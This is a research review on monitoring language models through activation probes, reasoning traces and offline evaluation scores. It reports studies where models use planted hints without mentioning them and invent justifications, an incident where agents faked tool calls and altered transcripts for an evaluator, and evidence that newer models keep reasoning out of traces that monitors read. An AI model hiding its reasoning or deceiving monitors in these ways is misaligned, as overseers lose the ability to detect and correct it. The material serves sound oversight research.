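The authorization probe had an AUROC of 1.000, yet it did worse than a score based only on the requested action, without information about whether the user had permission. All of the probe's interventions went to real violations, but many of these were minor. The action-only score led to some needless interventions on authorized requests, but it concentrated on the operations that could do the most damage.

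Multiplying the probe's score by the severity of the operation reduced the loss to 2.155 and lowered the AUROC to 0.954. An invented example shows how both can happen. Suppose there are two authorized and two unauthorized reads, each with severity 1, and two authorized and two unauthorized deletions, each with severity 10. Only two requests can be reviewed. The probe scores unauthorized reads at 0.99, unauthorized deletions at 0.95 and all authorized requests at 0.20, so the two unauthorized reads are reviewed and both unauthorized deletions go through. After weighting, the unauthorized deletions score 9.5 and are reviewed first. But authorized deletions now score 2.0, above the unauthorized reads at 0.99, so the AUROC falls from 1.00 to 0.75. These ranking errors are harmless here because they occur below the cutoff and don't change which requests are reviewed.

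The best practical score came from Qwen's output rather than its activations. It was the difference between Qwen's output scores for "block" and "allow" when prompted to choose between them, multiplied by severity, and its loss was within 0.004 of the ideal. Erramilli added this comparison and the text classifier after seeing the original results, so they are not independent confirmation. Still, anyone with access to the output scores would have had no reason to use the probe for this task.

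### Scores that shift between groups

The weighted probe fell short of the ideal because its scores were not comparable across types of request, even though the underlying probe had classified every request correctly. The test requests fell into four equal groups, based on whether the operation (deletion) and the prompt format (XML) were new to the probe. Within each group, the probe ranked every unauthorized request above every authorized one, but its scores were higher in some groups than in others.

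Suppose a probe scores unauthorized deletions at 0.95 in the familiar format and 0.75 in the new one, and scores no authorized request above 0.50. Its AUROC is 1.00, but when reviews are scarce, they go to deletions in the familiar format first and may run out before reaching the rest. In the test, with a single cutoff, 63.2 percent of interventions went to deletions in the familiar format and only 18.4 percent to deletions in XML. The probe caught 29.2 percent of the unauthorized requests in the XML group, compared with 69.8 percent for the output score. The probe's loss on that group was 5.007, compared with 3.059 for the action-only score.

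An operator could adjust the scores separately for each group or reserve some reviews for each group. Erramilli could not test these fixes because the data for setting the scores contained no deletions or XML prompts. An operator would have the same problem with any type of request that first appears after deployment.

### Four checks on an internal signal

Erramilli proposes four checks before anyone says that an internal signal helps with safety:

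1. **Does the model's output already suffice?** The comparison should use the full set of output probabilities, since a single sampled answer discards most of the information. If the output is good enough, there is no need for a probe.
2. **Does the input already suffice?** The comparison is a text-only baseline trained on the same labels as the probe.
3. **Is the signal there when nobody asks for a verdict?** Asking a model whether a request is allowed may create the signal that the probe then detects, so the same cases should also be run with a neutral prompt.
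4. **Does it work under the intended policy?** The test should use the base rate, review budget, groups of users or requests, and costs expected in deployment.

The authorization probe fails the first check, and on the second, the text classifier did about as well as the weighted probe. The task could not address the third check because every prompt asked for a verdict. The probe fails the fourth because of the shifts between groups. The high-stakes probe does better on the second check, since adding it to a text classifier caught more cases at both budgets. None of the checks tests whether a signal causes the behavior.

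Scores based on a model's written work must also add predictive value beyond what is already known. In *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models judge the records of AI agents writing tests for software bugs. They asked whether a judge's score helped predict if a test would really detect the bug, once they knew how the test ran on the unfixed code and the resources used to produce it. Scores from four smaller judges did not clearly improve the prediction. Scores from a judge with 32 billion parameters raised the AUROC by 0.050, but by only 0.020 when the baseline also included eight simple counts, such as how many files the agent had read.

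The first check calls for caution because the model in the authorization task had no incentive to give a false verdict, so its output could be taken at face value. Erramilli cites an investigation of a 2026 security incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which agents tried to alter transcripts they believed an evaluator would inspect and successfully faked some tool calls. A probe that adds nothing when outputs are truthful might become useful when they are deceptive, but this can't be assumed. ObserverBench does not test models or attackers that adapt to the monitor.

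## Reasoning traces, planted hints and hard problems

A reasoning trace is the easiest readout to use because a person or a second model can read what the model wrote before it answered, without recording activations or training a probe. But the model may leave out whatever determined its answer. To measure how often this happens, researchers need to know the real influence in advance, so they plant a hint.

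### Planted hints

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. Some hints were neutral, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favored option A, or invented metadata that listed the answer. Others were more troubling, such as a note that the model had gained unauthorized access to a system and could decide whether to use the answer it found there. When a hint had influenced an answer, Chen and colleagues checked whether the model's reasoning trace mentioned it.

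When Claude used a hint, it mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time, and R1 did so 39 percent of the time. For the group of hints that included unauthorized access, the rates were 41 percent for Claude and 19 percent for R1. Traces that omitted the hints were substantially longer on average than those that mentioned them, so the models were not leaving hints out to save space.

Chen and colleagues thought training on harder tasks might help, because a model that relied more on its trace might write down more of what it used. They rewarded Claude for correct answers to difficult math and coding problems. The share of used hints that Claude mentioned rose at first, by 63 percent in relative terms on MMLU and 41 percent on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. It then leveled off at 28 percent on MMLU and 20 percent on GPQA.

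Another experiment rewarded the models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to follow the hint in more than 99 percent of cases, but in most test settings they mentioned it less than 2 percent of the time. Often they made up a justification instead. Asked what raises the risk of cancer and given a hint toward "fish", a model might argue at length for fish without mentioning the hint.

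A monitor that searched these traces for a mention of the hint would have missed most of the cases. But the tasks did not require a trace, since a model can take in "the answer is A" without writing anything down. Chen and colleagues acknowledged that harder tasks might force a model to reveal more.

### Clues that take work to decode

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested this possibility in its August 2025 paper *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*. The researchers replaced the multiple-choice questions with math problems whose answers are whole numbers, so that a model couldn't succeed by guessing. They kept only problems that the model had failed in all ten attempts. If the model then solved one when given a clue, it had almost certainly used the clue.

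The researchers wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. One was a fake record of a software change that gave the expected answer as 4,002 plus the length of a Latin phrase. The phrase has 54 characters, so the answer is 4,056. They measured the probability a model gave to the correct reading of each clue when it had to respond at once. They called a clue trivial if that probability was at least 99 percent, and said it required a reasoning trace if it was 1 percent or less. The three kinds of hint they copied from Anthropic's tests were trivial for every model.

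By default, the models mostly ignored the clues and tried to solve the problem. METR therefore used a rather unnatural prompt that pushed them to use the clues. This prompt may also have made them mention the clues more often.

Whether the traces were faithful depended on the definition. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 × 2", and a model writes that it had to multiply 8 by 2 in a dream, later adds 7, and answers 23. Under a strict definition, this trace is unfaithful because it misstates where the numbers came from. METR also used a relaxed definition, under which a trace is faithful if it either acknowledges the clue or contains every major step of the reasoning. The example meets this definition because it includes both the multiplication and the addition. A trace in which the model attributes 23 to divine inspiration is unfaithful under both definitions.

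The models were unreliable under the strict definition, even on complex clues. But METR found only three plausibly unfaithful runs under the relaxed definition, out of 21,272 in which the clue required a reasoning trace.

METR then tested whether a monitor could detect that a model had used a clue. The monitor, OpenAI's o3, was given the math problem, the trace and the answer, but not the prompt containing the clue. On new prompts, it detected 99.3 percent of the runs that used a clue and correctly identified 96.2 percent of those that did not. It still detected 99 percent when the clue was trivial, although traces were often unfaithful in those cases.

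A trace can therefore be informative even when it is not an honest account. If a model has no way to solve a problem but suddenly writes the right answer, a reader can notice the missing steps whatever explanation the model gives.

That gap may also make the detector look better than it would be elsewhere. All the runs with clues involved problems the model could not solve, while the runs without clues involved problems it had solved at least once, so the detector may partly have been telling the two kinds of problem apart. False alarms would also be a problem if clue use were rare. If one run in 100 used a clue, only about one flag in five would be correct.

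### Answers that exist before the reasoning ends

Another way to test a trace is to check whether the model has already settled on its answer while it still appears to be working. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the final answer from many points in traces by DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, using three methods. They trained a probe on the model's activations up to each point. They also cut the trace off there and made the model answer immediately. And they gave the partial trace to another language model, which named the answer the trace had reached or said there wasn't one yet.

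Ordinary linear probes on a single token did little better than guessing, because no single token in a long trace reliably holds the answer. The probe that worked learns which tokens to weight most and combines their activations.

On MMLU, whose questions mostly test recall, the probe could predict the answer well almost from the start, long before the trace revealed it to a reader. On the harder GPQA questions, both the probe and the reader started near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between how fast the two improved as the trace went on. A figure near zero means that each stretch of text told the reader about as much as it added to the probe's accuracy:

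| Model | MMLU, probe | MMLU, forced answer | GPQA, probe | GPQA, forced answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.505 | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.435 | 0.334 | 0.227 | 0.185 |

Forcing an answer shows the same pattern as the probes and involves no training. The pattern is therefore unlikely to arise only because the probes, which were trained on MMLU questions, worked less well on GPQA. The contrast is much sharper for DeepSeek-R1 than for GPT-OSS, whose traces lagged behind its answers even on the hard questions.

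How early the probe can read the answer depends on model size as well as question difficulty. On the same MMLU questions, the probe's accuracy on a 1.5-billion-parameter version of R1 started near chance and rose sharply only in the second half of the trace. On the full 671-billion-parameter model, the probe could read the answer early, possibly because the larger model can recall answers that the smaller one has to work out.

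Boppana and colleagues also stopped the model as soon as the probe was confident enough. This cut the text by up to 80 percent on MMLU and 30 percent on GPQA with similar accuracy. Stopping early amounts to ablating the rest of the trace, and on the easy questions most of the text had little effect on the answer.

Some of the unnecessary text was still informative. Backtracking and sudden realizations appeared almost exclusively in responses where the probe's prediction also shifted a lot, so a reader can take them as a sign that the model was uncertain about the question. They are less reliable for telling when the model's answer changed, because the evidence on whether they occur at the same point as the shifts was inconsistent.

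In *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models*, Li, Damianou and colleagues (2025) looked for the same divide by inserting a flawed step halfway through reasoning traces from Qwen 3-4B, a small open model. They tracked how closely the model's activations matched a direction that separates safe requests from unsafe ones. In "hard" cases the inserted step shifted the activations for many steps afterward, while in "easy" cases the effect soon faded. But they had defined hard cases as those where tampering with the trace changed the result. One would expect a lasting change inside the model in such cases, so the finding is weaker support than it first appears.

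### The argument from necessity

In *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind use this pattern to argue for monitoring. They distinguish a trace that rationalizes an answer the model has already reached from a trace that does part of the computation. A rationalization can leave out the real reason for the answer, but if a model can't do something without working it out in writing, a monitor should be able to see the work.

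A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can take in a row. Attention can pass a result to later tokens, but a result that first appears in a high layer can reach only the layers above it. To continue the calculation beyond the last layer, the model has to write the result down, so that it enters again at the first layer. The model must therefore write out some of its working when a task needs more consecutive steps than the layers allow.

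If dangerous behavior takes this much reasoning, a monitor doesn't need every trace to be faithful. METR makes a similar point about planning covert sabotage, which is probably too complicated for a model to do without using its trace.

Emmons and colleagues tested the idea on Gemini models with GPQA questions. Simple hints put a wrong answer in the metadata around the question, while complex hints required the model to calculate the wrong answer from a rule. The models often followed simple hints without mentioning them. They followed complex hints only slightly more often than chance would predict, and often mentioned the hint when they did.

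*CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, 2026) repeated this experiment on eleven models from six families. It used only questions that each model could usually answer correctly, since a model may be more likely to follow a hint when it can't solve the question. This restriction roughly halved how often Gemini 2.5 Flash followed complex hints.

Their main measure is the share of questions on which a model follows a hint without mentioning it, minus the share on which it picks that answer with no hint. If those shares are 25 and 5 percent, the result is +0.20. For simple hints, scores ranged from +0.03 to +0.38, and GPT-5.5 had the highest. For complex hints, scores dropped close to zero in most models, although Qwen3.5-122B still scored +0.17 on a somewhat different kind of complex hint. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed complex hints often, but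 it nearly always mentioned them.

The result Emmons and colleagues reported is therefore not specific to Gemini, but it's less clear that necessity explains it. A model might ignore a complex hint because it can't decode the hint, or because it is less likely to cheat when it has to spell out what it is doing. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

Dhoot and colleagues also measured necessity directly, by subtracting a model's accuracy at decoding a hint without a trace from its accuracy with one. They used five types of hint at three levels of difficulty. Most models needed a trace to multiply large numbers, but Claude Opus 4.8 hardly did, with a difference of at most 0.12. Most models could solve logic puzzles without a trace, but gpt-oss-120b needed one. So a developer can't tell from the task alone whether a given model needs to write out its reasoning.

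Whether a model needed to write out its reasoning to use a hint also did not predict whether it did so. Models that could decode a hint without writing anything usually wrote out the reasoning anyway, and the rate of following a hint without mentioning it did not exceed 30 percent for any combination of model and hint type. This is good news for monitoring today, but it is a weaker guarantee than if models had to write out their reasoning to use the hint. Developers could remove the habit of writing it out, for instance by penalizing incriminating traces during training, but this would not remove a limit on what a model can compute without writing.

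Ordinary training can also change this habit. Dhoot and colleagues tested simple hints on the versions of OLMo-3 released after each stage of its training. The model followed hints most often after fine-tuning on example responses, but it was also most likely to disclose them at that stage. After the next stage, which trains a model to prefer the better of two responses, it followed hints less often and was less likely to disclose the ones it followed. In many of the traces that didn't disclose the hint, the model reasoned to the hinted answer and presented it as its own. The final stage, reinforcement learning, made the model follow hints even less often but did not restore the earlier rate of disclosure.

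### Necessary for the answer, or for what the monitor is looking for

A model may need its trace to reach an answer without needing it for the thing the monitor is meant to detect. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, build their objection on this distinction. Their example is a model that diagnoses a patient from symptoms, laboratory values and personal details, while a monitor tries to determine whether the patient's age influenced the diagnosis. They separate four levels:

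| Level | What the model needs the trace for | The patient's age in the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Possibly nothing | The model could name the disease at once |
| 1 | Reaching the answer | The model has to convert the laboratory values in writing, but can then take age into account in one step |
| 2 | Processing the monitored property | Age subtly biases the written working and can't act apart from it |
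| 3.m | At least *m* steps in a row mainly about that property | The model has to reason about age at some length |

Here a step is the computation of one token. Each level includes the requirements of the levels above it in the table.

Bürger and colleagues tested the lower levels on hard classification tasks. One of them asks a model to assign patients to ten thyroid conditions from 22 facts, such as age, medication and hormone levels. They deleted one fact from the prompt, had the model write 1,000 traces with the fact and 1,000 without, and compared how often it gave the correct diagnosis. If *p₁* is the share of correct answers with the fact and *p₀* the share without it, then

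$$R=\frac{p_1-p_0}{p_1},\qquad M=\min\left(1,\frac{\pi}{R}\right)$$

*R* is the smallest share of correct answers that the fact must have influenced, π is the share of correct answers whose traces use the fact as a reason, and *M* is the monitorability score. Suppose a model is right 50 percent of the time when it knows the patient's sex and 40 percent when it does not. Then *R* is 0.10/0.50, or 20 percent. If only 1 percent of the correct answers have traces that reason from the patient's sex, *M* is 0.01/0.20, or 0.05. Repeating the fact at the start of the trace doesn't count as using it, because models often copy out the whole patient record before they begin reasoning.

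To reach level 1, Bürger and colleagues kept only cases where the model had less than a 1 percent chance of giving the correct answer without a reasoning trace, so the model could not have been rationalizing an answer it already had. Even so, the patient's sex influenced at least 19 percent of Qwen3-8B's correct thyroid diagnoses, and a medication field labeled "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24 percent. The model almost never cited either as a reason in its traces. Sex and age had a similar unstated influence in a second medical dataset.

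Bürger and colleagues tested whether the two thyroid facts affected the answer directly at the end of the trace or through the trace itself. They took traces that the model had written without a given fact and found the earliest point after which its answer no longer changed. They inserted the fact there, held the trace and its activations fixed, and made the model answer. This produced only about 7 percent of the full effect for the patient's sex and 14 percent for the medication field. Most of the influence must therefore have passed through the trace, which puts these failures at level 2.

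So the trace helped cause the diagnosis, and even carried the influence of the patient's sex to it, but a monitor reading the trace would not have learned that sex mattered. With trivial clues, the model could do without the trace, yet METR's detector still caught nearly every case. Whether a trace reveals a particular influence is therefore a separate question from whether it helps cause the answer.

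The calculation assumes that a fact with a clear effect, here at least 8 percentage points, is one of the key factors in the answer and belongs in the trace. If the trace omits such a fact, the monitor misses an influence that changed diagnoses. This is so even when the influence is a slight bias spread over many sentences, which arguably no one could state as a reason and which the model may therefore be excused for omitting.

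These results don't refute the experiment by Emmons and colleagues. Decoding a complex hint takes a series of steps devoted to the hint. Bürger and colleagues consider such decoding very likely to be level 3.*m*, and METR's hardest clues seem to belong at that level too. Bürger and colleagues expect traces to become dependable when *m* is large enough but have not tested this. They studied only harmless behavior, in models with at most 31 billion parameters.

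The kind of misbehavior a monitor is meant to catch therefore matters. Sabotaging a project over many steps probably requires dedicated reasoning, while a tendency to favor one sex or one company's products requires no plan and can bias the model's reasoning a little at a time. Nobody has yet measured which of these two kinds the most dangerous behaviors fall under.

### Three kinds of monitorability test

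The experiments so far require different things of a monitor. *Monitoring Monitorability* (2026), by Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, sorts such tests into three kinds and defines monitorability as how accurately a monitor can predict a chosen property of a model's actions.

An *intervention* test changes something in the prompt, such as adding a hint, and checks whether the monitor can tell that the change influenced the model. The planted hints and the deleted patient facts are both intervention tests. A *process* test is about how the model got to its answer, for example whether it used a certain theorem in a math problem. An *outcome-property* test is about the result itself, such as whether a program the model wrote cheats on its tests.

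A model's reasoning trace can reveal misbehavior without revealing what caused it. If a coding agent writes "I'll make the tests pass without fixing the bug", a monitor can easily detect the cheating, but it may not be able to detect that a phrase in the prompt led the agent to cheat.

OpenAI scores a monitor by multiplying the share of true cases it flags by the share of other cases it doesn't flag. A monitor that flags everything scores zero, and one that flags half of all cases at random scores 0.25. METR's detector would score 0.993 × 0.962, or about 0.96. Like AUROC, this score does not depend on the base rate.

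Intervention tests are the hardest to score, because they don't show which individual answers the change influenced. If a model picks the hinted option 30 percent of the time without a hint and 50 percent with it, some of the answers that match the hint would have been the same without it. Bürger and colleagues therefore make claims only about sets of traces. They also leave out the second half of OpenAI's score, since the experiment can't show that a fact had no influence on a particular answer. But a trace that listed every fact as influential would get a perfect score under their method.

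Another error arises when a researcher keeps only the prompts where a hint seemed to have a large effect. Some of those effects will be due to chance, and the model will then appear to be hiding an influence that was never there. To avoid this, Bürger and colleagues used one batch of traces to choose the cases and a fresh batch to score them. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a similar safeguard to OpenAI's published tests.

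Guan and colleagues found that frontier models were generally but not perfectly monitorable on these tests. Monitors did better when they had access to the reasoning trace than when they had only the model's actions, and longer traces were typically easier to monitor.

### What newer models can do without writing

The argument from necessity supports trusting a monitor only on tasks that a model can't do without writing out its reasoning, and that set is shrinking. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the institute's figures for math without written working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best model tested earlier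 managed problems of about 6 minutes. The institute also found that newer models are better at keeping things out of their traces when told to, although they still struggle to do so throughout very long traces.

The institute had warned of such changes in May 2026 in *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026). In December it reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) that some of the properties had weakened faster than expected. OpenAI's tests suggest the same. According to the company's system card for Astra, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, the model's traces contain less incriminating information about misbehavior than those of earlier models.

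Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text, seems to be part of the cause. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models with lower *perplexity* after pretraining reason better without a trace. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Some changes to a model's architecture also improved reasoning without a trace.

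Developers can't avoid this effect by giving up an optional technique, because lowering perplexity is the main purpose of pretraining. Wang and colleagues call silent reasoning an imperfect stand-in for monitorability. A model that can solve a problem silently may still write out its reasoning, as most of the models tested by Dhoot and colleagues did. Wang and colleagues still expect traces to become less useful for monitoring as models grow more capable.

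Correct results can therefore go out of date. A clue that Claude 3.7 Sonnet needed a trace to use may be easy for a model released a year later to use without one. METR's detector could also lose one of its likely advantages. An answer without a derivation is suspicious when the model could not have found it otherwise, but not when the model routinely solves hard problems without showing its work. To keep relying on the argument from necessity, a developer has to measure what each new model can do without a trace.

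### The case against reading traces as explanations

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) objects to treating a trace as an explanation of how a model reached its answer, a broader practice than monitoring. For a trace to be a faithful explanation, the paper requires that its steps affect the answer, that the answer dep/ends on those steps rather than on a hidden motive, and that the trace includes every critical cause. It also asks for sound reasoning, though less strictly, since a model may really have reasoned badly.

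Reasoning traces often don't accurately describe how a model reached its answer. In one case, a model received a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. Its trace looked like an ordinary derivation, but an analysis of its activations showed that it had worked backward from the 4 and chosen an intermediate value of 0.8 to fit. In another case, a model asked how it had added 36 and 59 described carrying digits, although its activations showed that it had partly relied on something like a memorized table of approximate sums.

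Barez and colleagues also had GPT-4o classify excerpts from 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought reasoning. They found that 21.7 percent of the papers based a method or a safety argument on the assumption that the trace reflects the model's real computation. So did 14 of the 35 medical papers and 14 of the 37 papers on autonomous systems.

They accept much of the argument from necessity. They agree that the trace can be part of the computation on hard tasks, and that a monitor can benefit from it as long as some sign of harmful intent appears. But a model may rely on its trace for one prompt and not for the next, so they want researchers to test faithfulness task by task.

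They also point out that a model may need to produce the tokens in a trace without needing their content. Some models solve more problems when they can produce meaningless filler, such as a row of dots, before answering. Others perform about as well after training on corrupted traces as on correct ones. If accuracy falls when a researcher removes the trace, the cause may therefore be the lost computation rather than the lost content. This applies mainly to work that a model can do in parallel. A row of dots gives the model more activations to compute with but does not carry an intermediate result back to the first layer, so a long chain of dependent steps should still have to appear in the text in some form.

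Researchers can test whether a step in a reasoning trace matters by deleting or altering it and checking whether the answer changes. When researchers removed the step "144 = 12 × 12" from a trace about the square root of 144, the model still answered 12, so that step had little effect. A changed answer is harder to interpret. Barez and colleagues warn that the model might never have written the edited trace itself, so its answer may change because the text is strange rather than because the step was important. Ablations that set activations to zero have the same weakness.

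## Whether a change in the signal predicts a change in behavior

A developer who has just changed a model may want to know whether a drop in a deception probe's average score means that the model now deceives people less often. Answering this requires a record of many changes, because in any single change the score and the behavior may have moved together by chance. This is the meta-analytic approach from medicine, with model changes in place of clinical trials. Suppose a new system prompt lowers the probe's average score from 0.40 to 0.30 and the share of deceptive answers from 12 to 9 percent. That gives one pair of effects, −0.10 and −3 percentage points. With enough pairs, the developer can fit a line to most of them and check how well it predicts the change in behavior in the rest.

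Few people have done this for AI systems. Two experiments on model internals show how a readout can mislead, but neither includes enough treatments to estimate a treatment-level R².

### Equal shifts, unequal effects

In *Gathered, Not Admitted*, Mazaheri (2026) gave the open model Qwen3.6-27B a passage and a table that paired four languages with symbols, such as Japanese with K and Turkish with Z. The model had to give the symbol for the passage's language. Mazaheri measured the signal with a *Jacobian lens*, which translates an activation from partway through the model into a ranking of possible output tokens. The higher "Japanese" ranks, the closer the activation is to a form the model could report.

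Mazaheri then patched in activations from a passage in another language at layer 39. If Turkish activations replace Japanese ones, the lens should rank "Turkish" higher, and a model that uses the new information should answer Z. Mazaheri tried three patches, which replaced the whole activation, only the attention contribution from that layer, or only the output of a single attention head.

The whole-activation, attention and single-head patches moved the readout by similar amounts (1.83, 1.68 and 1.63), on a scale where each point is roughly a tenfold improvement in rank. If 1,000 tokens outranked "Turkish" before the patch, about 14 would still do so after the largest shift and about 22 after the smallest. But the model's preference for the predicted symbol over the other wrong ones rose by 2.56 with the whole-activation patch and by only 0.44 and 0.35 with the other two. In 80 trials, the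 whole-activation patch switched the answer to the predicted symbol 29 times, the attention patch once and the single-head patch never.

On individual trials, the size of the readout shift also poorly predicted the effect on behavior, with correlations of 0.27, 0.18 and 0.08 for the three patches. The correlation across the three patch averages is 0.98, because the patch with the largest shift also had the largest effect, but with only three treatments this provides almost no evidence that the readout predicts behavior. A gap of 0.15 in the readout would also have to account for a sixfold difference in behavior.

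When Mazaheri edited the patched activations to remove the direction the lens uses for the new language, the rate of predicted answers fell by a third to a half. Removing a random direction of the same size had almost no effect. The signal was therefore partly on the causal path, but a shift of a given size in the signal could accompany a large change in behavior or hardly any.

### The message that drew the most attention

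In *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models*, Santana and Vico (2026) compared five prompt interventions. They gave Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, 50 tasks that required a command-line tool, and made the tool fail every time. After at least five failed attempts and a rise in the model's uncertainty, they inserted a message and recorded whether the model eventually gave up. They also measured the model's attention to the message and applied probes they had trained on short stories to detect eight emotions.

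| Message | Attention to it | "Resigned" probe | Tasks abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 8% |
| Technical, impersonal | 0.250 | 0.63 | 8% |
| Technical, first person | 0.295 | 0.63 | 12% |
| Reassuring, first person | 0.427 | 1.20 | 36% |
| Reassuring, impersonal | 0.466 | 1.24 | 14% |
| Reassuring, words scrambled | 0.548 | 0.49 | 8% |

The scrambled message drew the most attention, but the model gave up no more often with it than with no message. Across the five messages, the correlation between attention and how often the model gave up was only 0.15. Santana and Vico think attention was higher when the wording was more unusual.

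The probe predicted abandonment somewhat better, since the two messages that raised its reading also had the highest abandonment rates. But the impersonal reassurance raised the reading as much as the first-person version did, and it led to 7 abandoned tasks instead of 18. Someone using the probe to choose between these two messages would have expected the same result from both.

Five messages are too few to establish how well either readout predicts behavior, especially when one message accounts for nearly all the change. Attention to a message can't be measured when there is no message, so the attention column allows comparisons between messages but not with an untreated model.

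### Why the two kinds of agreement are independent

Schultzberg's *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) works out the statistics of this problem for products built on language models. Companies often test a new version offline, by grading its answers to a fixed set of tasks, before trying it on real users. Schultzberg asks when a better offline score is enough to justify releasing the new version without a live test, which randomly assigns users to the old or new version.

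People usually defend such a score by showing that it agrees with human judgment on individual answers. Schultzberg proves that agreement within each change does not imply agreement across changes, or the reverse, by giving a counterexample for each direction.

In the first, each change raises the score by 1 or 2 points, and the outcome depends on the change only through the score. But the outcome rises with the score for half the changes and falls with it for the other half:

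| Change | Effect on score | Outcome per point of score | Effect on outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| B | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| C | +2 | +½ | +1 |
| D | +2 | −½ | −1 |

Within any one change, the score meets Prentice's criterion and can predict the outcome of each case almost perfectly. But either C or D could have produced a 2-point rise in the score, so a developer can't tell from the rise whether the change helped.

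In the second example, every change moves the score and the outcome by the same amount, but the random variation in the two is unrelated. If a change adds 2 points to both, a case with the change that scores 5 has an expected outcome 2 points higher than a case without it that also scores 5, so the score fails Prentice's criterion. Among cases that all have the change, or all lack it, the score doesn't predict the outcome at all.

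These are extreme cases, and in practice a signal that flags behavior well may often predict changes in behavior well too, and vice versa. But the proof shows that this can't be inferred from flagging results, so a deception probe's AUROC can't replace a record of past changes in its signal and in behavior.

### Noise makes a good signal look weak

A record of past changes contains estimates rather than true effects. Each offline test uses a limited number of tasks and each live test a limited number of users, so both effects include random error. This lowers the R² that a developer will observe:

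$$R^2_{\text{observed}}=\kappa_S\,\kappa_Y\,R^2_{\text{true}},\qquad \kappa=\frac{\text{variance of true effects}}{\text{variance of true effects}+\text{variance of noise}}$$

Schultzberg's example is a customer-support agent. The true effects on its offline score have a variance of 4 and the noise has a variance of 1, so κ for the score is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. For the outcome, the share of customers whose problem the agent resolves, both variances are 0.09, so κ is 0.5. If the true R² is 0.6, the developer will observe an R² of 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24 and may give up on a useful score.

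We can subtract the noise if we have a margin of error for each past test. Noise inflates the two variances but does not change the covariance, as long as the errors in the two effects are unrelated. In the example, the squared covariance is 0.216 and the inflated variances are 5 and 0.18, which gives 0.216/(5 × 0.18) = 0.24. Subtracting the noise reduces the variances to 4 and 0.09, which gives 0.216/(4 × 0.09) = 0.6.

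The correction needs a lot of data. Schultzberg simulated records of 200 past changes with a true R² of 0.5 and as much noise as signal. The uncorrected estimate averaged 0.13 and the corrected one 0.53, but a typical corrected estimate was still off by about 0.17.

It also fails if the errors in the two measurements are correlated. With a correlation of 0.3, a true R² of 0.6 came out as 0.86, and with a correlation of 0.5 it came out as 0.98. Anyone testing a probe could easily cause this by measuring the probe scores and the behavior on the same sampled answers. A sample that happens to contain more lies than usual will raise both, so the probe will seem to track the treatment when it is only tracking chance variation between samples. Using separate prompts for the two measurements avoids this.

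### When the judge treats the two versions differently

More data doesn't reduce grading errors. Companies often use a language model to grade the answers, and it makes mistakes. If it makes them at the same rates on both versions, they only shrink the apparent effect. For example, if the grader passes 90 percent of good answers and 5 percent of bad ones, the measured improvement will be 85 percent of the true improvement.

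The sign can reverse if the grader is slightly less accurate on one version. Suppose 63 percent of the old version's answers are good and 65 percent of the new version's are. The grader passes 90 percent of the old version's good answers but only 87 percent of the new version's, perhaps because it dislikes their style. It still passes 5 percent of bad answers from either. The pass rates are then

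$$0.90\times0.63+0.05\times0.37=58.55\%,\qquad 0.87\times0.65+0.05\times0.35=58.30\%$$

A real improvement of 2 points looks like a decline of 0.25. Grading more answers makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct this error. To detect the problem, the developer needs people to label answers from both versions and check the grader's accuracy on each.

A probe's flag rates can mislead in the same way if the probe detects a smaller share of deceptive answers after training, so the developer should first test the probe on labeled answers from the new model.

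### Relying on the signal cuts off the evidence

Schultzberg uses the relationship between the two effects to decide whether to release a change, drop it or test it live. In the customer-support example, the developer accepts at most a 10 percent risk that a released change has no benefit or does harm. The developer then releases changes that raise the score by at least 2.94 points, drops those that lower it by at least 3.02, and tests the rest live. Even with a true R² of 0.6, about 80 percent of changes need a live test.

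Once the rule is in use, changes that greatly raise the score skip the live test, so the developer won't learn from live tests if such gains stop helping users. The remaining live tests cover only changes with moderate effects on the score, where the old relationship may still hold.

Partway through one simulation, gains beyond a certain size began to reduce the benefit to users. The rule kept releasing about 19 of every 150 changes, and 31 percent of those releases failed to help or did harm. A statistical monitor of the remaining live tests detected the problem in only 1.7 percent of runs.

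Schultzberg proposes running live tests on a random share of the changes that the rule would release anyway. The share must be random so that it represents all the released changes. Auditing 40 percent of releases caught the problem in 96 percent of runs, typically three or four release rounds after it began. The tests can run alongside the release without delaying it. An AI company that skipped behavioral tests whenever a probe looked good would need similar audits.

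### The Upworthy headlines

Schultzberg tried the method on public data from Upworthy, a website that tested different headlines for the same article on randomly assigned readers. After exclusions, 183 tests remained, each with one change of headline. GPT-4o-mini rated how clearly each headline described what readers would get, and the outcome was the share of readers who clicked.

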